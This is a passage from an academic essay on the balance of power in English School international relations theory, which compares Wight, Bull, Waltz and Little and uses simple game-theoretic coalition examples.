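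The traditions correspond loosely to the nine senses. A rationalist tends to use "balance of power" for the principle of even distribution, and a realist for the existing distribution and the advantages it offers. Individual thinkers do not always fit one tradition. In his lectures, Wight at one point put Morgenthau, the most famous realist of his generation, among the Grotians.

### Does society rest on the balance?

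Scholars still disagree about which tradition Wight belonged to, and the answer affects what he can contribute to the English School's case. Molloy argues that Wight's theory of international society has a realist foundation. States seek power, their rivalry produces alliances and a balance, and the need to manage that rivalry produces diplomacy, conferences and law. The struggle for power in the Italian wars of the Renaissance, for example, created the conditions for modern diplomacy. On this reading, international society rests on the balance, so law and custom can channel the desire for power but cannot control it.

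Molloy has good textual evidence. In *Power Politics*, Wight maintains that in international affairs "law and institutions are governed and circumscribed by the struggle for power". In his lectures he said that rationalism civilised politics, revolutionism gave it vitality, and realism was the "controlling disciplinary factor". Molloy traces this to the belief in original sin that Wight shared with Butterfield. In 1948 Wight called the state "a simple beast" that lives by self-preservation and hungers for power.

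The case is weaker on the nine senses. Molloy lists five of them, from equal gains at the expense of the weak to predominance, and argues that they all point to a realist logic. But the five leave out the even distribution of power and the principle that power should be evenly distributed, which Wight compared to a constitution. A list that started from that principle would be much less Machiavellian.

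Other interpreters have described Wight differently. Bull thought him closest to the Grotians, if one had to choose, but decided that he stood outside all three traditions. Roger Epp stresses Wight's Christianity and denies that realism dominated his thought. Wight told his students that "my prejudices are Rationalist" and that he had grown less realist while giving the lectures. Hall considers even *Power Politics*, which many call a realist classic, arguably consistent with the later Grotian work. Molloy accepts that Wight's personal sympathies may have shifted but thinks this leaves the structure of the theory unchanged.

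*The English School* (2022), a review of Wight's collected papers in the Dublin Review of Books, acknowledges that he saw realism as predominant in both theory and practice. But it also quotes his view that war does not disprove international society, "because war is followed by peace", just as accommodation eventually follows ideological conflict.

*Systems of States* offers a better answer to Molloy. Molloy is probably right that the balance preceded many of the formal institutions of international society, but if a states-system cannot arise without some cultural unity, then a society of some kind exists before the balance does. The Italian cities that first exchanged resident ambassadors already shared a church, a learned language and much of their law. Rivalry may explain why they developed diplomacy when they did, but their common culture made it possible.

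Molloy can point out that in the same book Wight finds "unremitting suspicion, tension, hostility" in triangular systems, which shows that he took little comfort from a common culture. A common culture may let rulers understand one another without making them trust one another. Wight never worked out how much common culture a balance requires, or whether states without one could make do with a few rules that served all their interests.

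## Bull: the balance as one of five institutions of international society

Wight left open how much culture states must share. In much of his best-known book, *The Anarchical Society*, Hedley Bull (1977) argued that a short code of rules can be enough. He set out to explain how order can exist among independent states without a government above them, and he gave the balance of power a central part in the explanation.

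Bull's method differed from Butterfield and Wight's, which treated international society as something Europeans had made over centuries. Bull, who had studied philosophy in Sydney, asked what any group of states would need to count as a society. Hall (2012), in *Taming the Anarchical Society*, sees this as a deliberate attempt to rescue the idea of international society. By the mid-1970s the European empires had almost gone, and Bull's older colleagues were gloomy about its prospects once the West no longer dominated it. If such a society could rest on common interests, it did not have to decline with the culture that first produced it. Hall's contrast is a little too sharp, since Bull did not rely on abstract reasoning alone. Andrew Hurrell, introducing the 2002 edition of Bull's book, points out that Bull also set his reasoning against the history that had shaped people's sense of common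 purpose.

### Order as a pattern that serves a purpose

Bull thought that order in social life was purposive, a pattern of activity that sustains certain elementary goals. He used books as an illustration. A row of books on a shelf has an order that a heap on the floor lacks, but a reader who wants to find a particular volume needs the books arranged by author or subject. Every society, whatever else it values, tries to give its members some security against violence, some assurance that others will keep their promises, and possessions secure enough that they don't need defending every day.

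He derived these goals from ordinary facts about people. They can injure one another and sometimes do. They depend on one another for material needs, so they have to make agreements. Goods and generosity are both limited, and if either were unlimited, nobody would need rules of property. A government may help people meet these goals, but the reasoning doesn't require one. Bull observed that some peoples have kept order without any ruler, and he thought states could do without one better than individuals could.

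States limit violence first by sparing envoys, and further by accepting that only states may wage war, and only within certain bounds. Among states, keeping promises means respecting treaties, and stable possession means that each state recognizes the others' authority over their own territory.

Bull added goals peculiar to international society: the survival of the society of states, the independence of its members, and peace, meaning that states are normally not at war. He ranked the society's survival above both peace and the independence of any single member. This ranking explains much of what he later conceded about the balance of power.

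A common interest in the goals does not produce order by itself. States A and B may both want a quiet frontier and still disagree about whether a fort ten miles behind it is a threat. They need rules that specify what conduct the common interest requires. Bull used "rules" broadly, to cover treaty law, moral principles, custom and the "rules of the game" that governments work out without formal agreement, sometimes without even discussing them. A rule may begin as a working habit of this last kind, become established practice, acquire moral force and finally enter a treaty. Bull thought many rules about diplomats and the conduct of war had developed this way.

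### Eight tasks and no government

Bull listed eight things that must happen to a rule for it to be effective. The government does most of these things within a modern state, but in international society, according to Bull, states themselves do them, separately or together.

| A rule must be | How states manage this without a government |
|---|---|
| Made | They consent to it, by treaty or by settled custom |
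| Communicated | They declare it officially, and show by their conduct that they accept it |
| Administered | Their own officials do the supporting work, or they set up an international body for it |
| Interpreted | Each government judges what the rule means and argues with those who read it differently |
| Enforced | The injured state helps itself, by force if necessary, with what support it can find |
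| Legitimised | Governments persuade one another to accept the rule as valid |
| Adapted | They agree on a new rule, or some states break the old one and the rest let it lapse |
| Protected | They maintain the conditions in which respect for rules is possible |

In Bull's theory, the balance of power helps protect the rules of international society. States may make a rule carefully, publish it and agree on its meaning, but it will have little effect if one of them can safely ignore it. Bull's first example of protecting the rules was therefore the diplomacy and war by which states preserve a general balance. His other examples included containing ideological conflicts, controlling armaments, and meeting some demands of dissatisfied states so that they do not turn against the whole arrangement.

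As Little explains, Bull thought that the most basic rules of international society, including those on sovereignty, non-intervention and diplomatic immunity, depend on reciprocity, which a preponderant state can disregard. Suppose states A, B, C and D have strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and have agreed not to arrest one another's ambassadors. A has good reason to comply, because the others can arrest its ambassadors in return and could together defeat it if the quarrel grew. If A reaches 70 by conquering C and D, B can no longer deter it from breaking the rule, because A can arrest B's ambassador and threaten war if B retaliates.

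Protection differs from the other seven tasks because the rule does not require it. An agreement about ambassadors, for example, does not oblige B to ally with C. Bull recognised this and accepted that measures taken to protect the rules might conflict with international law.

Hall complains that Bull names the eight tasks but spends barely three pages on how states perform them. He also asks whether states, which are collections of political bodies, can be aware of one another as people in a society are. Hall is right about the brevity, which weakens Bull's account of protection most. B's alliance with C may preserve the conditions for international law, but it also keeps B safe. Bull needed to show that governments sometimes act for the sake of the common arrangement, and an alliance that serves both purposes is not enough evidence of that.

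### The five institutions

Bull used the term "institutions" for the forms of collaboration through which states carry out these tasks. An institution in this sense is a set of habits serving "common goals", and it needs no headquarters or staff. His five institutions, which do not include the United Nations, are the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war, and the management of international affairs by the great powers.

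Bull included war in the list even though his account of order starts with limits on violence. International society had put an end to private wars, and states had used public war to enforce law, to stop a power from becoming dominant and occasionally to bring about just change. Bull described war as "an inherently normative phenomenon", because without some rules nobody could distinguish a war from a mass of killings or say who was fighting whom. He also knew that war could destroy international society, and thought that nuclear weapons had made this danger much greater.

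As Little describes Bull's view, the great powers form something like a club. A club needs more than one member, so neither ancient Rome nor imperial China was a great power in this sense. Members have rights, such as a recognised sphere of influence, and duties, which include preserving the general balance, not creating crises for one another and keeping their wars limited. Bull wrote that Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany were "not properly speaking great powers", since they rejected these duties and tried to overthrow international society.

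This definition makes great-power status depend on recognition as well as strength, which fits the rest of Bull's theory. But if a state loses the title by defying the balance, then great powers uphold the balance by definition, and the behaviour of Napoleon and Hitler can no longer count as evidence about whether they do.

### Kinds of balance

In the book's chapter on the balance, *The Balance of Power and International Order* (1977), Bull adopted Vattel's definition and then sorted balances by four pairs of terms.

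A simple balance has two powers and a complex balance has three or more. The rivalry of France and the Habsburgs in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries came close to a simple balance. By the middle of the eighteenth century, Britain, Russia and Prussia had joined France and Austria in a complex one. Wight had used a similar distinction to compare how freely states changed partners, but Bull was more interested in how much equality each kind of balance requires. If one of two powers has 60 and the other 40, the weaker power can restore the balance only by increasing its own strength. A complex balance tolerates larger differences, as the earlier example of 40, 30, 20 and 10 showed. Bull added that no historical balance had been perfectly simple or complex.

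Bull was uneasy about using a single measure of power, as these figures do. He wrote that states move on "many chessboards". During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were the main players in nuclear deterrence, but Japan mattered more than the Soviet Union in trade and investment. But a government with a strong position on one board can often use it on another, so Bull thought that nobody could do without some idea of overall power, even though it is hard to estimate.

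For Bull, a general balance exists when no power is preponderant in the system as a whole, and a local balance exists when none is preponderant in a particular region. In the 1970s he saw local balances in the Middle East and the Indian subcontinent, but Soviet preponderance in Eastern Europe and American preponderance in the Caribbean. The general balance between the superpowers was compatible with both situations, and it did not prevent the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

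People may also believe in a balance that does not exist. During the winter of 1939–40, many Europeans thought the Allies and Germany were evenly matched, but a few weeks of fighting in the spring proved them wrong. Bull distinguished a subjective balance, which people believe exists, from an objective one, which actually does. He held that a general belief in the balance was necessary, since governments act on their estimates, but that a balance resting on mistaken estimates would be "fragile and impermanent". Richard Little contrasts him on this point with Hans Morgenthau, who thought power ultimately impossible to measure and so placed more weight on agreement among governments about how it was distributed.

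This belief is weaker than the shared idea that Butterfield described. Four governments may agree on how many divisions each has, and that none can defeat the rest, yet feel no duty to keep things that way. The subjective balance concerns their beliefs about the distribution of power, but whether the balance is an institution depends on what they think they owe one another.

Bull distinguished between fortuitous and contrived balances. A fortuitous balance arises without anyone aiming at it. As an example, he imagined two powers, each seeking total mastery, whose balance is merely "a moment of deadlock in a struggle to death between two contending powers". A contrived balance results at least partly from the deliberate policy of one or more parties. A government may balance deliberately even when it has no real alternative, so Bull did not equate this distinction with one between fate and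 free choice.

A contrived balance can be as modest as one state building ships to stop another from outgrowing it. It takes more calculation for a state to side with the weaker of two others, as Hiero of Syracuse did when he sent help to Carthage. Bull agreed with Hume that the ancients knew this policy. Trying to maintain a balance across an entire states-system is much harder, because a government must think of all the states as one field of forces and needs constant news of them. Bull dated this policy to fifteenth-century Italy, where it grew with the spread of resident embassies, and thought it took firm hold in the rest of Europe only in the seventeenth century.

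A state with such a policy might still be pursuing it alone, so Bull described a further development in which the members of a system treat the balance as a common goal. They can then collaborate to preserve it, and each accepts a responsibility not to upset it, which Bull described as "self-restraint as well as the restraint of others". He found this idea in the coalitions against Louis XIV and in the settlement of Utrecht. Only this kind of balance fits his definition of an institution, because the other kinds, even when deliberate and skilful, are not practices shaped towards a shared goal.

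### What the balance does, and to whom

Bull argued that the balance of power has served international order in three ways. A general balance has prevented one power from conquering the whole system and turning it into a universal empire. Local balances have protected states in particular regions from being absorbed or dominated by a stronger neighbour. Both kinds have provided the conditions in which diplomacy, war, international law and great-power management could operate.

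Bull did not include peace among the functions of the balance of power, because he thought its purpose was to preserve the system of states, and sometimes states can do that only by fighting.

The balance does not protect every state. Between 1648 and 1914, large European states absorbed many small ones, often justifying this as compensation that kept the great powers level with one another. Poland was the best-known victim. Bull conceded that the principle must look brutal to a state sacrificed to it. But he argued that if strong states were going to take territory from weak ones, it was better for international order that they did so without also fighting one another. This follows from his ranking the survival of international society above the independence of any one member. A Polish patriot could accept this argument and still see no reason to value that kind of order.

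Little extends the point beyond Europe. In the nineteenth century national feeling made it harder for governments to trade European provinces for the sake of equilibrium, and they took up the practice in Africa instead. Fourteen states met in Berlin in 1884–85, and by 1914 European powers had divided almost the whole continent into about fifty territories, largely by agreement and with considerable restraint towards one another. By Bull's criteria this was an example of the balance working as an institution, though only the participating states shared the "common goals".

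Bull agreed with older jurists that international law was impossible without a balance of power. Yet a state may have to break the law to keep the balance, for instance by attacking a rising power that has not yet injured anyone. Bull called this a paradox and gave the balance priority. Little remarks that he supplied no examples of such an attack. Examples would have been useful because a government that wants a war for other reasons can easily claim that the balance requires one, and Bull's only test of such a claim was the judgement of other governments.

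Nuclear weapons complicated the list of services further. Bull regarded mutual deterrence between nuclear powers as related to the balance of power but distinct from it. Two states with very unequal arsenals can deter each other if each could still inflict unbearable damage after being attacked. Deterrence also concerns only one ingredient of power, and it depends above all on each side's belief that the other is willing to retaliate. It is meant to preserve peace, whereas the balance is meant to preserve the society of states, by war if necessary. Little treats deterrence as effectively a sixth institution in Bull's scheme.

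### Whether the balance comes first

In Bull's formal account, the balance supports the other four institutions. Hurrell writes in his foreword to Bull that without a balance and stable understandings among the major powers, international law, international organisations and shared values would be "so many castles in the air". But Little (2014), in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society*, finds that Bull's own analysis leads to the conclusion that all five institutions depend on one another, and that the other four do much to sustain the balance.

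Diplomacy is the clearest case. A minister in London can't adjust British policy to Russia's strength without knowing roughly how strong Russia is, and by the eighteenth century governments relied on resident ambassadors for this information. Host governments cooperated up to a point, because they wanted potential enemies to see their strength and be deterred, but they hid anything that would help an enemy plan an attack. Bull had said that a policy of balancing across the whole system presupposes continuous diplomacy, so by his account at least this form of the balance can't have come before it.

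Law helps by defining which bodies are sovereign states and what each may do to the others, which gives governments some common standard for judging whether a rival has gone too far. War has usually been the last resort against a power that would not stop. The great powers have also redrawn the map together after major wars, and Little thinks Bull underestimated these settlements. Bull called war the basic determinant of the system's shape, but Little argues that the peace negotiations fit that description better, because there the victors had to find a distribution of power that the other great powers would accept and the smaller ones would tolerate.

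The mutual dependence of diplomacy and the balance of power need not be circular, because the two can develop together in small steps. A rough balance may give governments enough security to exchange ambassadors, whose reports may then allow a more careful balance.

It does, however, change what Bull's theory implies. If the balance came entirely from the distribution of power and everything else rested on it, international society would have a foundation that was not itself social, which is close to the realist theory Molloy attributes to Wight. If the five institutions sustain one another, a decline in diplomacy or law could weaken the balance even if the relative strength of states stayed the same. A theorist of automatic balancing would not expect this, so the mutual version gives the English School a more distinctive claim, and one that historians could in principle check.

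### System and society

The largest difficulty in Bull's account comes from his distinction between an international system and an international society, on which much of the book depends. In a system, states must take one another into account. They form a society when they are also "conscious of certain common interests and common values", regard themselves as bound by common rules, and share in the working of common institutions. Bull counted the balance among the institutions of a society, but he also said that a balance can arise in a mere system, where there are no institutions.

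Little finds the same tension in Bull's account of history. Butterfield persuaded Bull that the ancient world had no conception of the balance of power, yet Bull also described the European balance as only one example of something found in "many periods and continents".

Keeping Bull's terms apart resolves part of the difficulty. An accidental deadlock between two would-be conquerors belongs to a system, and a balance that states pursue as a common goal belongs to a society. Many balances fit neither description. If B, C and D ally against A purely out of fear, their balance is contrived, but none of them need feel bound by any rule. The distinction between fortuitous and contrived balances therefore does not match the one between system and society, and Bull never fully explained how the two distinctions are related.

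Little solves this by separating two processes within the contrived balance. In the adversarial process, states restrain their rivals by arming and forming alliances. In the associational process, they also restrain themselves and bargain over a distribution of power that all the great powers can accept. Little finds both in Bull, but notes that Bull barely discusses the associational process in his chapter on the balance. This is a serious gap, because Bull's claim that the balance is an institution depends on states restraining themselves. Most of the relevant material is in his discussion of the great powers.

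Other scholars close to the English School would drop the distinction between system and society. Alan James began the criticism in 1993. On Little's account, James argued that nobody can conceive of a system in Bull's sense without including some of the features Bull reserved for a society, and that any society must contain states that take account of one another. It is hard to imagine two states that constantly calculate about each other but have no rules. Regular contact already requires them to spare each other's messengers. If they fight, they will eventually want a truce or an exchange of prisoners, and both require some understanding about what each side may do.

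Robert Jackson thought Bull had noticed a real difference but named it badly. He preferred to distinguish instrumental behaviour, which follows from self-interest, from behaviour that follows from legal and moral obligation. He feared the word "system" would encourage people to see statesmen as objects moved by a structure. Barry Buzan kept the mechanical sense of the term but placed what Bull called a system at one end of a range of international societies. States at that end engage mainly in power politics. Further along, they coexist under rules, then cooperate, and at the far end they share the same values.

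James's objection succeeds if Bull meant that there are two separate kinds of world. Bull sometimes wrote as though there were, and his historical examples of a system without a society, such as the first meetings of the Spanish with the Aztecs and Incas, are poor. Little observes that most of these were isolated encounters, and it is doubtful that they amounted to lasting systems.

But Bull also used the distinction to describe the struggle for power and regulated dealings as elements present together in the same international relations, and the best reply to James starts from this use. He warned against treating international society as the only element, or even the dominant one. He also thought that it survived during a major war, when each side denied having anything in common with the other, by going "underground". On this view, a government may send spies to a rival's dockyards and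 entertain the rival's ambassador on the same day. "System" and "society" then describe different practices, and one can ask which contributes more to maintaining a particular balance.

James's point about messengers can also be answered more directly by distinguishing conventions from norms. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to. A spares B's envoys so that B will spare A's. If A sees more to gain from killing an envoy than it would lose by retaliation, the convention gives it no reason to hold back. Under a norm, A would owe an explanation for the killing, and C and D could object even though their own envoys were safe. Bull thought that a state offering even a dishonest pretext for war acknowledges that it owes others an explanation. James shows that any lasting system will probably have conventions, but not that its members will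 regard them as binding, which for Bull was the mark of a society. Bull's own account of working habits hardening into moral principles implies that the boundary between system and society is gradual, but the two can still be quite different conditions.

The reply makes Bull's thesis harder to test. If both elements are always present, historians have no pure system to compare with a society and can only ask whether balances last longer where states feel more strongly bound. The Cold War is an awkward case because its general balance lasted for decades, although Bull did not think it was the product of a concert like that of the nineteenth century, in which the great powers had collaborated to maintain an equilibrium. He thought it contained only elements of such collaboration, which the superpowers ought to strengthen. A defender of Bull can point to the understandings about nuclear weapons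 that Washington and Moscow developed, while a sceptic will say that the superpowers kept to them because they feared destruction. Both explanations are probably partly true.

Bull also denied that rivalry creates an inevitable tendency towards a balance of power. He thought such a tendency would exist only if all states sought to maximise their relative power, and they don't. When ministers ask for larger armies, colleagues who would rather spend the money on something else refuse them, so a threatened state may fail to balance even when it could afford to. This is a good reply to theorists who assume that states always want more power, but it is less effective against those who assume only that states want to survive.

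## The opposing view: balances form without anyone intending them

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz assumed only that states want to survive, since a state that doesn't survive can't pursue any other goal. He left the other goals open. As Little quotes him, they "may range from the ambition to conquer the world" to a simple wish to be left alone. Waltz argued that because states want to survive and have no government over them, balances of power will keep forming whatever rulers believe about them. If he was right, Fénelon's doctrine and Bull's institution describe how Europeans talked about balances that would have formed anyway.

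### The comparison with a market

Suppose a town has a dozen bakers who each want to make a living and don't care about the general price of bread. A baker who charges much more than the others loses customers, and one who charges less than the cost of flour has to close. Prices settle near a common level that nobody chose, and an economist can explain that level without knowing whether the bakers are greedy or devout.

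Waltz explained the balance of power in the same way. He studied the international political system apart from trade, law and culture, as economists often study an economy apart from the society around it, and he knew how much this left out. He kept only anarchy and the distribution of power among the few states strong enough to affect all the others. Each of these states has to provide for its own security and can't be sure what its rivals will do.

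Waltz also treated a state's power as a share of the total. If A and B each have a strength of 50 and A builds up to 60, B's share falls from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent, although B's own strength has not changed. B therefore has a reason to arm even if it has no opinion about equilibrium.

In Waltz's theory, governments may still plan their resistance to a rival in detail. He denied only that they need to aim at a balance, so his theory covers many of Bull's contrived balances as well as the fortuitous ones.

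### Competition and imitation

In Waltz's account, anarchy leads to balances through two processes. The first is competition. A state that neglects its defences may lose territory or its independence, so governments watch their rivals and copy what works. If state A's conscripts defeat state C's hired soldiers, state B will probably introduce conscription even if its ministers dislike the idea. Waltz called this strengthening from within "internal balancing" and the making of alliances "external balancing".

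The second process is socialization, by which states learn to behave as the others do. Great powers sometimes need one another's help, and they have developed what Waltz called "successful practices" for getting it, such as the conventions of diplomacy. A revolutionary government that refuses to follow them will find no allies, and will sooner or later conform. Little stresses that, on this view, states keep the conventions because they are useful, and may not have absorbed the values behind them.

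This gives Waltz a good reply to Butterfield. He can accept that eighteenth-century Europe had resident ambassadors, rules of conduct and a common vocabulary of the balance, and say that Europeans learned all of these things through competition.

The comparison with a market is also weak in other ways. Inefficient firms often go bankrupt but, as Little points out, great powers rarely disappear. The theory therefore has to rely mainly on imitation, and a government can imitate a successful rival only if it correctly identifies what made the rival successful. Little cites Hendrik Spruyt's evidence that very different kinds of political organisation survived in Europe long after the Middle Ages, which suggests that the pressure to imitate was not very strong. Competition among firms can also end in monopoly, but Waltz called a world with one great power "unnatural" and did not analyse it in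 his book. Little objects that no economist would dismiss monopoly on that ground.

A more basic objection is that markets depend on things economic theory doesn't explain. Little gives the example of a shopkeeper who hands over an expensive item in exchange for a cheque, a piece of paper with no value of its own. Economists don't explain why the shopkeeper accepts it, because they take for granted the banks, courts and general trust that make the cheque worth having. An English School theorist could say that Waltz similarly takes for granted the treaties and envoys through which states find allies.

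This objection shows that prices are a poor model of order without society, but not that a balance of power needs a society. Waltz thought his model applied to tribes and street gangs as well as states, and two gangs can keep each other off their streets without sharing an idea of equilibrium.

### What the theory predicts

Waltz accepted that his theory could not predict particular decisions, such as Germany's seizure of Alsace and Lorraine from France in 1871, although it led him to expect great powers to do things of that kind. He did not predict peace or equality either. He wrote that "only a loosely defined and inconstant condition of balance is predicted", and conceded that it is therefore hard to say that any given distribution of power refutes the theory. Any single distribution is therefore also weak evidence for the theory. The record of states-systems outside modern Europe provides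 a better test.

Alexander Wendt, who holds that the effects of anarchy depend on the ideas states have about one another, objects that Waltz assumed, without admitting it, that states want to keep what they already have. Wendt argues that states that wanted to overturn the existing order might join an aggressor and share the spoils, so the outcome depends on what states want as well as on their relative strength. Little replies that Waltz meant to leave states' motives open and thought anarchy would persist whatever they were. This is a fair reading of Waltz, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular state will resist an aggressor or help it.

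The theory is strongest when there are only two great powers. If A outgrows B, B has to respond itself, because no third power is strong enough to do it for B. With more great powers, each must also guess who will ally with whom. Among *n* powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 3 for three powers, 10 for five and 21 for seven. By Waltz's count, Europe always had at least five great powers between 1700 and 1935.

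Waltz recognised that states facing a common danger may leave the fighting to whichever of them is attacked first, and that allies may desert once a war has begun. He concluded that balances among several powers are less stable than a balance between two, but he still expected them to form. He did not think nuclear weapons had changed the underlying logic. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he wrote that they had decisively changed how some states provide for their security, but that international politics "remains a self-help arena".

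John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) offers a version of the automatic view that relies less on alliances. Mearsheimer accepts that neighbours often fail to combine in time, so one state may come to dominate a region, as the United States did in its own. In his view, geography prevents any state from dominating the world, and a power that is secure in its own region has good reason to stop a similar power from emerging elsewhere. Such a global balance requires no agreement among its members, but it does little to protect the weaker states within a region, the states Vattel advised to form confederacies.

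### A coalition that needs every member

A hypothetical example shows the difficulty of forming an alliance. State A, which hopes to dominate the system, has a strength of 45, while B has 25, C has 20 and D has 10. B and C together merely equal A, so A can be stopped only if all three of the others resist.

Each of the three must decide without knowing what the other two will do. Joining a coalition that succeeds is worth 7 to a state. Joining one that fails is worth 0, because A punishes those who opposed it. Staying out is worth 4, since A then dominates the system but leaves a neutral state some of its independence. Each of the three states faces the same choice:

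| What the other two states do | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | 7 | 4 |
| Only one joins | 0 | 4 |
| Neither joins | 0 | 4 |

If all three join, each receives 7, and a state that stayed out instead would receive only 4. If none joins, each receives 4, and a state that fought alone would receive 0. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no state can do better by changing only its own decision. All three would prefer the first, but their strengths and interests don't guarantee that they will reach it, so the same states with the same wish to survive may produce either a balance or the dominance of A.

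The outcome depends on what each state expects of the others. Suppose B thinks that C will join with probability *p*, that D will also join with probability *p*, and that the two decisions are independent. The chance that both will join is then *p*², and joining is worth 7*p*² to B on average. B should join only if

7*p*² > 4, or *p* > √(4/7) ≈ 0.76.

If B thinks each neighbour has a 75 per cent chance of joining, the coalition is worth about 3.9 to it, and it should stay out. At 80 per cent, the value rises to about 4.5, and B should join. C and D are making the same calculation about B. B may therefore stay out only because it suspects that C doubts D will join, even if all three were willing to fight.

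Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare.

A defender of Waltz can reply that fear changes the payoffs. If A treats neutral states so badly that staying out is worth only 1, joining is the better choice once *p* exceeds √(1/7), or about 0.38. The more dangerous A becomes, the less the others need to trust one another. This is probably the best argument for expecting coalitions to form without any shared doctrine, and it explains why they so often form late. But if B and C wait until A has conquered D and taken over its strength, A has 55 against their 45, and they can no longer stop it however much they trust each other.

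The defender might also point out that states don't have to decide at the same moment. If B commits itself publicly and irrevocably, and C then does the same, D has to choose between 7 and 4, so it joins. B and C can both foresee this, so self-interest alone brings all three into the coalition. The argument is correct, but it requires each state to know how the others value the outcome and to make a commitment it cannot withdraw. Under anarchy no court enforces an alliance, and Waltz himself expected some allies to desert. An army already in the field is a more convincing commitment than a signed treaty, but it can still be withdrawn.

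A shared idea of the balance could help in two ways. If B, C and D all know that resisting a would-be hegemon is the accepted policy, each has more reason to expect the others to join. The idea can also connect their decisions. The threshold of 0.76 assumes that B treats C's and D's choices as independent. If B believes that C and D follow the same principle, so that either both will join or neither will, it needs only a 4/7 (about 0.57) probability that they will join.

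The idea need not be noble to have these effects. A treaty or the memory of the last successful coalition could also have them. For three street gangs, a habit of meeting at a certain bridge whenever a fourth gang attacks one of them could be enough.

### When the smallest state can stay out

If the strengths are now 40, 27, 21 and 12, B and C together have 48, which is enough to stop A. B and D have only 39, and C and D only 33, so stopping A requires both B and C but not D.

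Unlike in the first example, A can now be defeated even if D stays out. Suppose this outcome is worth 9 to D, because it gains the security that the coalition provides without fighting. If B and C fight, D receives 9 by staying out and 7 by joining. If they don't, it receives 4 by staying out and 0 by joining. D therefore does better to stay out, however confident it is that B and C will fight.

This balance is easier to form than the first. B and C need only trust each other, so each should join if it thinks the probability that the other will join is above 4/7. But two states then bear the burden of protecting three. If B and C resent this, they may try to exclude D from the peace settlement, so that D gains less by staying out. They may also tell D that it had a duty to help, which makes sense only if D, or somebody whose opinion D cares about, accepts that such a duty exists.

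### Conventions and norms

In the first example, resisting A could become a convention, like sparing envoys. This would require shared expectations but not shared values. B could be a monarchy that fights for glory and C a republic that fights for its trade, provided each knows that the other will join in resisting A.

This creates a difficulty for Waltz, because a wish to survive is compatible with both equilibria and so can't explain why states reach one of them. It also creates a difficulty for Butterfield and Wight, who could be right that a lasting balance requires people to share something but wrong that it must be loyalty to international order or a common culture. Little notes that in 1993 Buzan used Waltz's own account of socialization to argue that common rules can develop without a common culture. This supports the possibility Wight had left open, that a few rules serving everyone's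 interests might be enough.

A convention lasts only while states do better by following it than by breaking it. In the first example, if A offers B part of C's territory in return for neutrality, the value to B of staying out rises from 4 to 8. B will then stay out even if it is certain that C and D will fight, because joining is worth at most 7. The convention gives B no reason to refuse the offer.

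A norm might keep B from accepting A's offer, because B would then have to justify itself to the others. Suppose that an unjustified breach lowers B's payoff by 2, whether through its ministers' scruples or the disapproval of other governments. A's offer is then worth only 6, and joining is again the better choice if B thinks that each of its allies will join with a probability above √(6/7), or about 0.93. The norm removes the temptation to betray the others, but B still has to trust them. A similar penalty could bring D into the war in the second example, where no convention would.

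Waltz could answer that the cost of 2 is only B's fear of finding no allies next time, so B is still pursuing its own interest, over a longer period. Little cites some support for this from sociology, an argument that people who conform under pressure often don't absorb the norm and "simply alter their behaviour to avoid sanctions". B's decision to fight would look the same to an observer whether it came from a norm or from prudence.

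Protests from governments unharmed by a breach suggest a norm, as do excuses from the government responsible. Neither is conclusive, because a government may protest for its own reasons and excuses are easy to make. Better evidence, which Butterfield's argument also needs, would be restraint by a state that could have gained from breaking the rule with little risk of punishment. Such cases are probably rare, and historians can easily mistake caution for a sense of obligation.

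### Little's two balances

The English School's most developed answer to Waltz is the contrast between adversarial and associational balances, which Little draws out of Bull and also applies to Morgenthau, Waltz and Mearsheimer. Great powers in an adversarial balance try to improve their own chances of survival, whereas in an associational balance they also accept collective responsibility for order in international society.

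A footnote in Little's earlier article, *Deconstructing the balance of power*, helps to explain the second idea. It describes a "communal" kind of power, which arises when people act together and does not involve one party submitting to another. In the first coalition example, B, C and D have a combined strength of 55 only as long as they cooperate, so each has some reason to care about the relationship as well as its own army.

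With this distinction, Little can concede much to Waltz. Adversarial balances may form wherever rivals fear one another, even where nobody has heard of the balance of power. An associational balance also developed in European international society, and it affects how the rivalry works, for example by giving victors a reason to follow Butterfield's advice and spare a beaten enemy. Both processes may operate at once, so evidence of ruthless competition doesn't by itself refute the English School.

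Little also finds the associational idea in the work of realists. In his reading, even Morgenthau feared that the restraints behind the older European balance had eroded during the nineteenth century, leaving the adversarial forces free to operate. Little finds it somewhat ironic that Waltz ends his book by suggesting that the two superpowers were moving from an adversarial balance towards an associational one. Waltz thought that greater power gives a state "a bigger stake in the system" and the ability to act for its sake. He could explain this cooperation by the small number of powers rather than by shared values, but his basic theory does not require states to act for the sake of the system.

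The distinction also guards against winning the argument by definition. Wendt allows that a mechanical equilibrium may arise among states that are unaware of it, but says that this "is not really a balance of power". If the English School adopted that definition, its claim that a balance requires shared ideas would be trivially true. Little counts both kinds as balances, which leaves open whether the associational kind lasts longer or restrains its members more.

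In the review essay *Reconceiving the balance of power* (2010), Zhang welcomes Little's associational balance as an important corrective to realism, but objects that Little never directly evaluates the distinction between associational and adversarial balances against the historical record. Zhang adds that Little doesn't fully develop his own combined model or sufficiently explore how the balance as a myth relates to the balance as a reality. The first objection is serious because both labels can fit the same behaviour. A great power that declines to annex a province may have accepted a responsibility to the others, or it may fear the coalition it would provoke.

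Realists are not in a much better position. Daniel Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), thinks they might salvage a "weak" variant of their theory, but would probably do better to study competition for power more broadly. He recommends that scholars study balancing and the balance of power in their own right, instead of treating them as belonging to realist theory. Applied to Little's distinction, this would mean finding rulers who could safely have taken more than they did, and examining what they and their ministers wrote at the time about why they stopped.

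## Did European rulers act on the norm?

Sofka (2001) thinks that the idea of a balance of power seldom governed what the monarchs and ministers of eighteenth-century Europe did, although they wrote about it constantly. In *The eighteenth century international system*, he finds such language throughout the papers of Fleury and Vergennes in France, Kaunitz in Austria, Panin in Russia and Frederick II of Prussia, and in virtually every important treaty after 1713.

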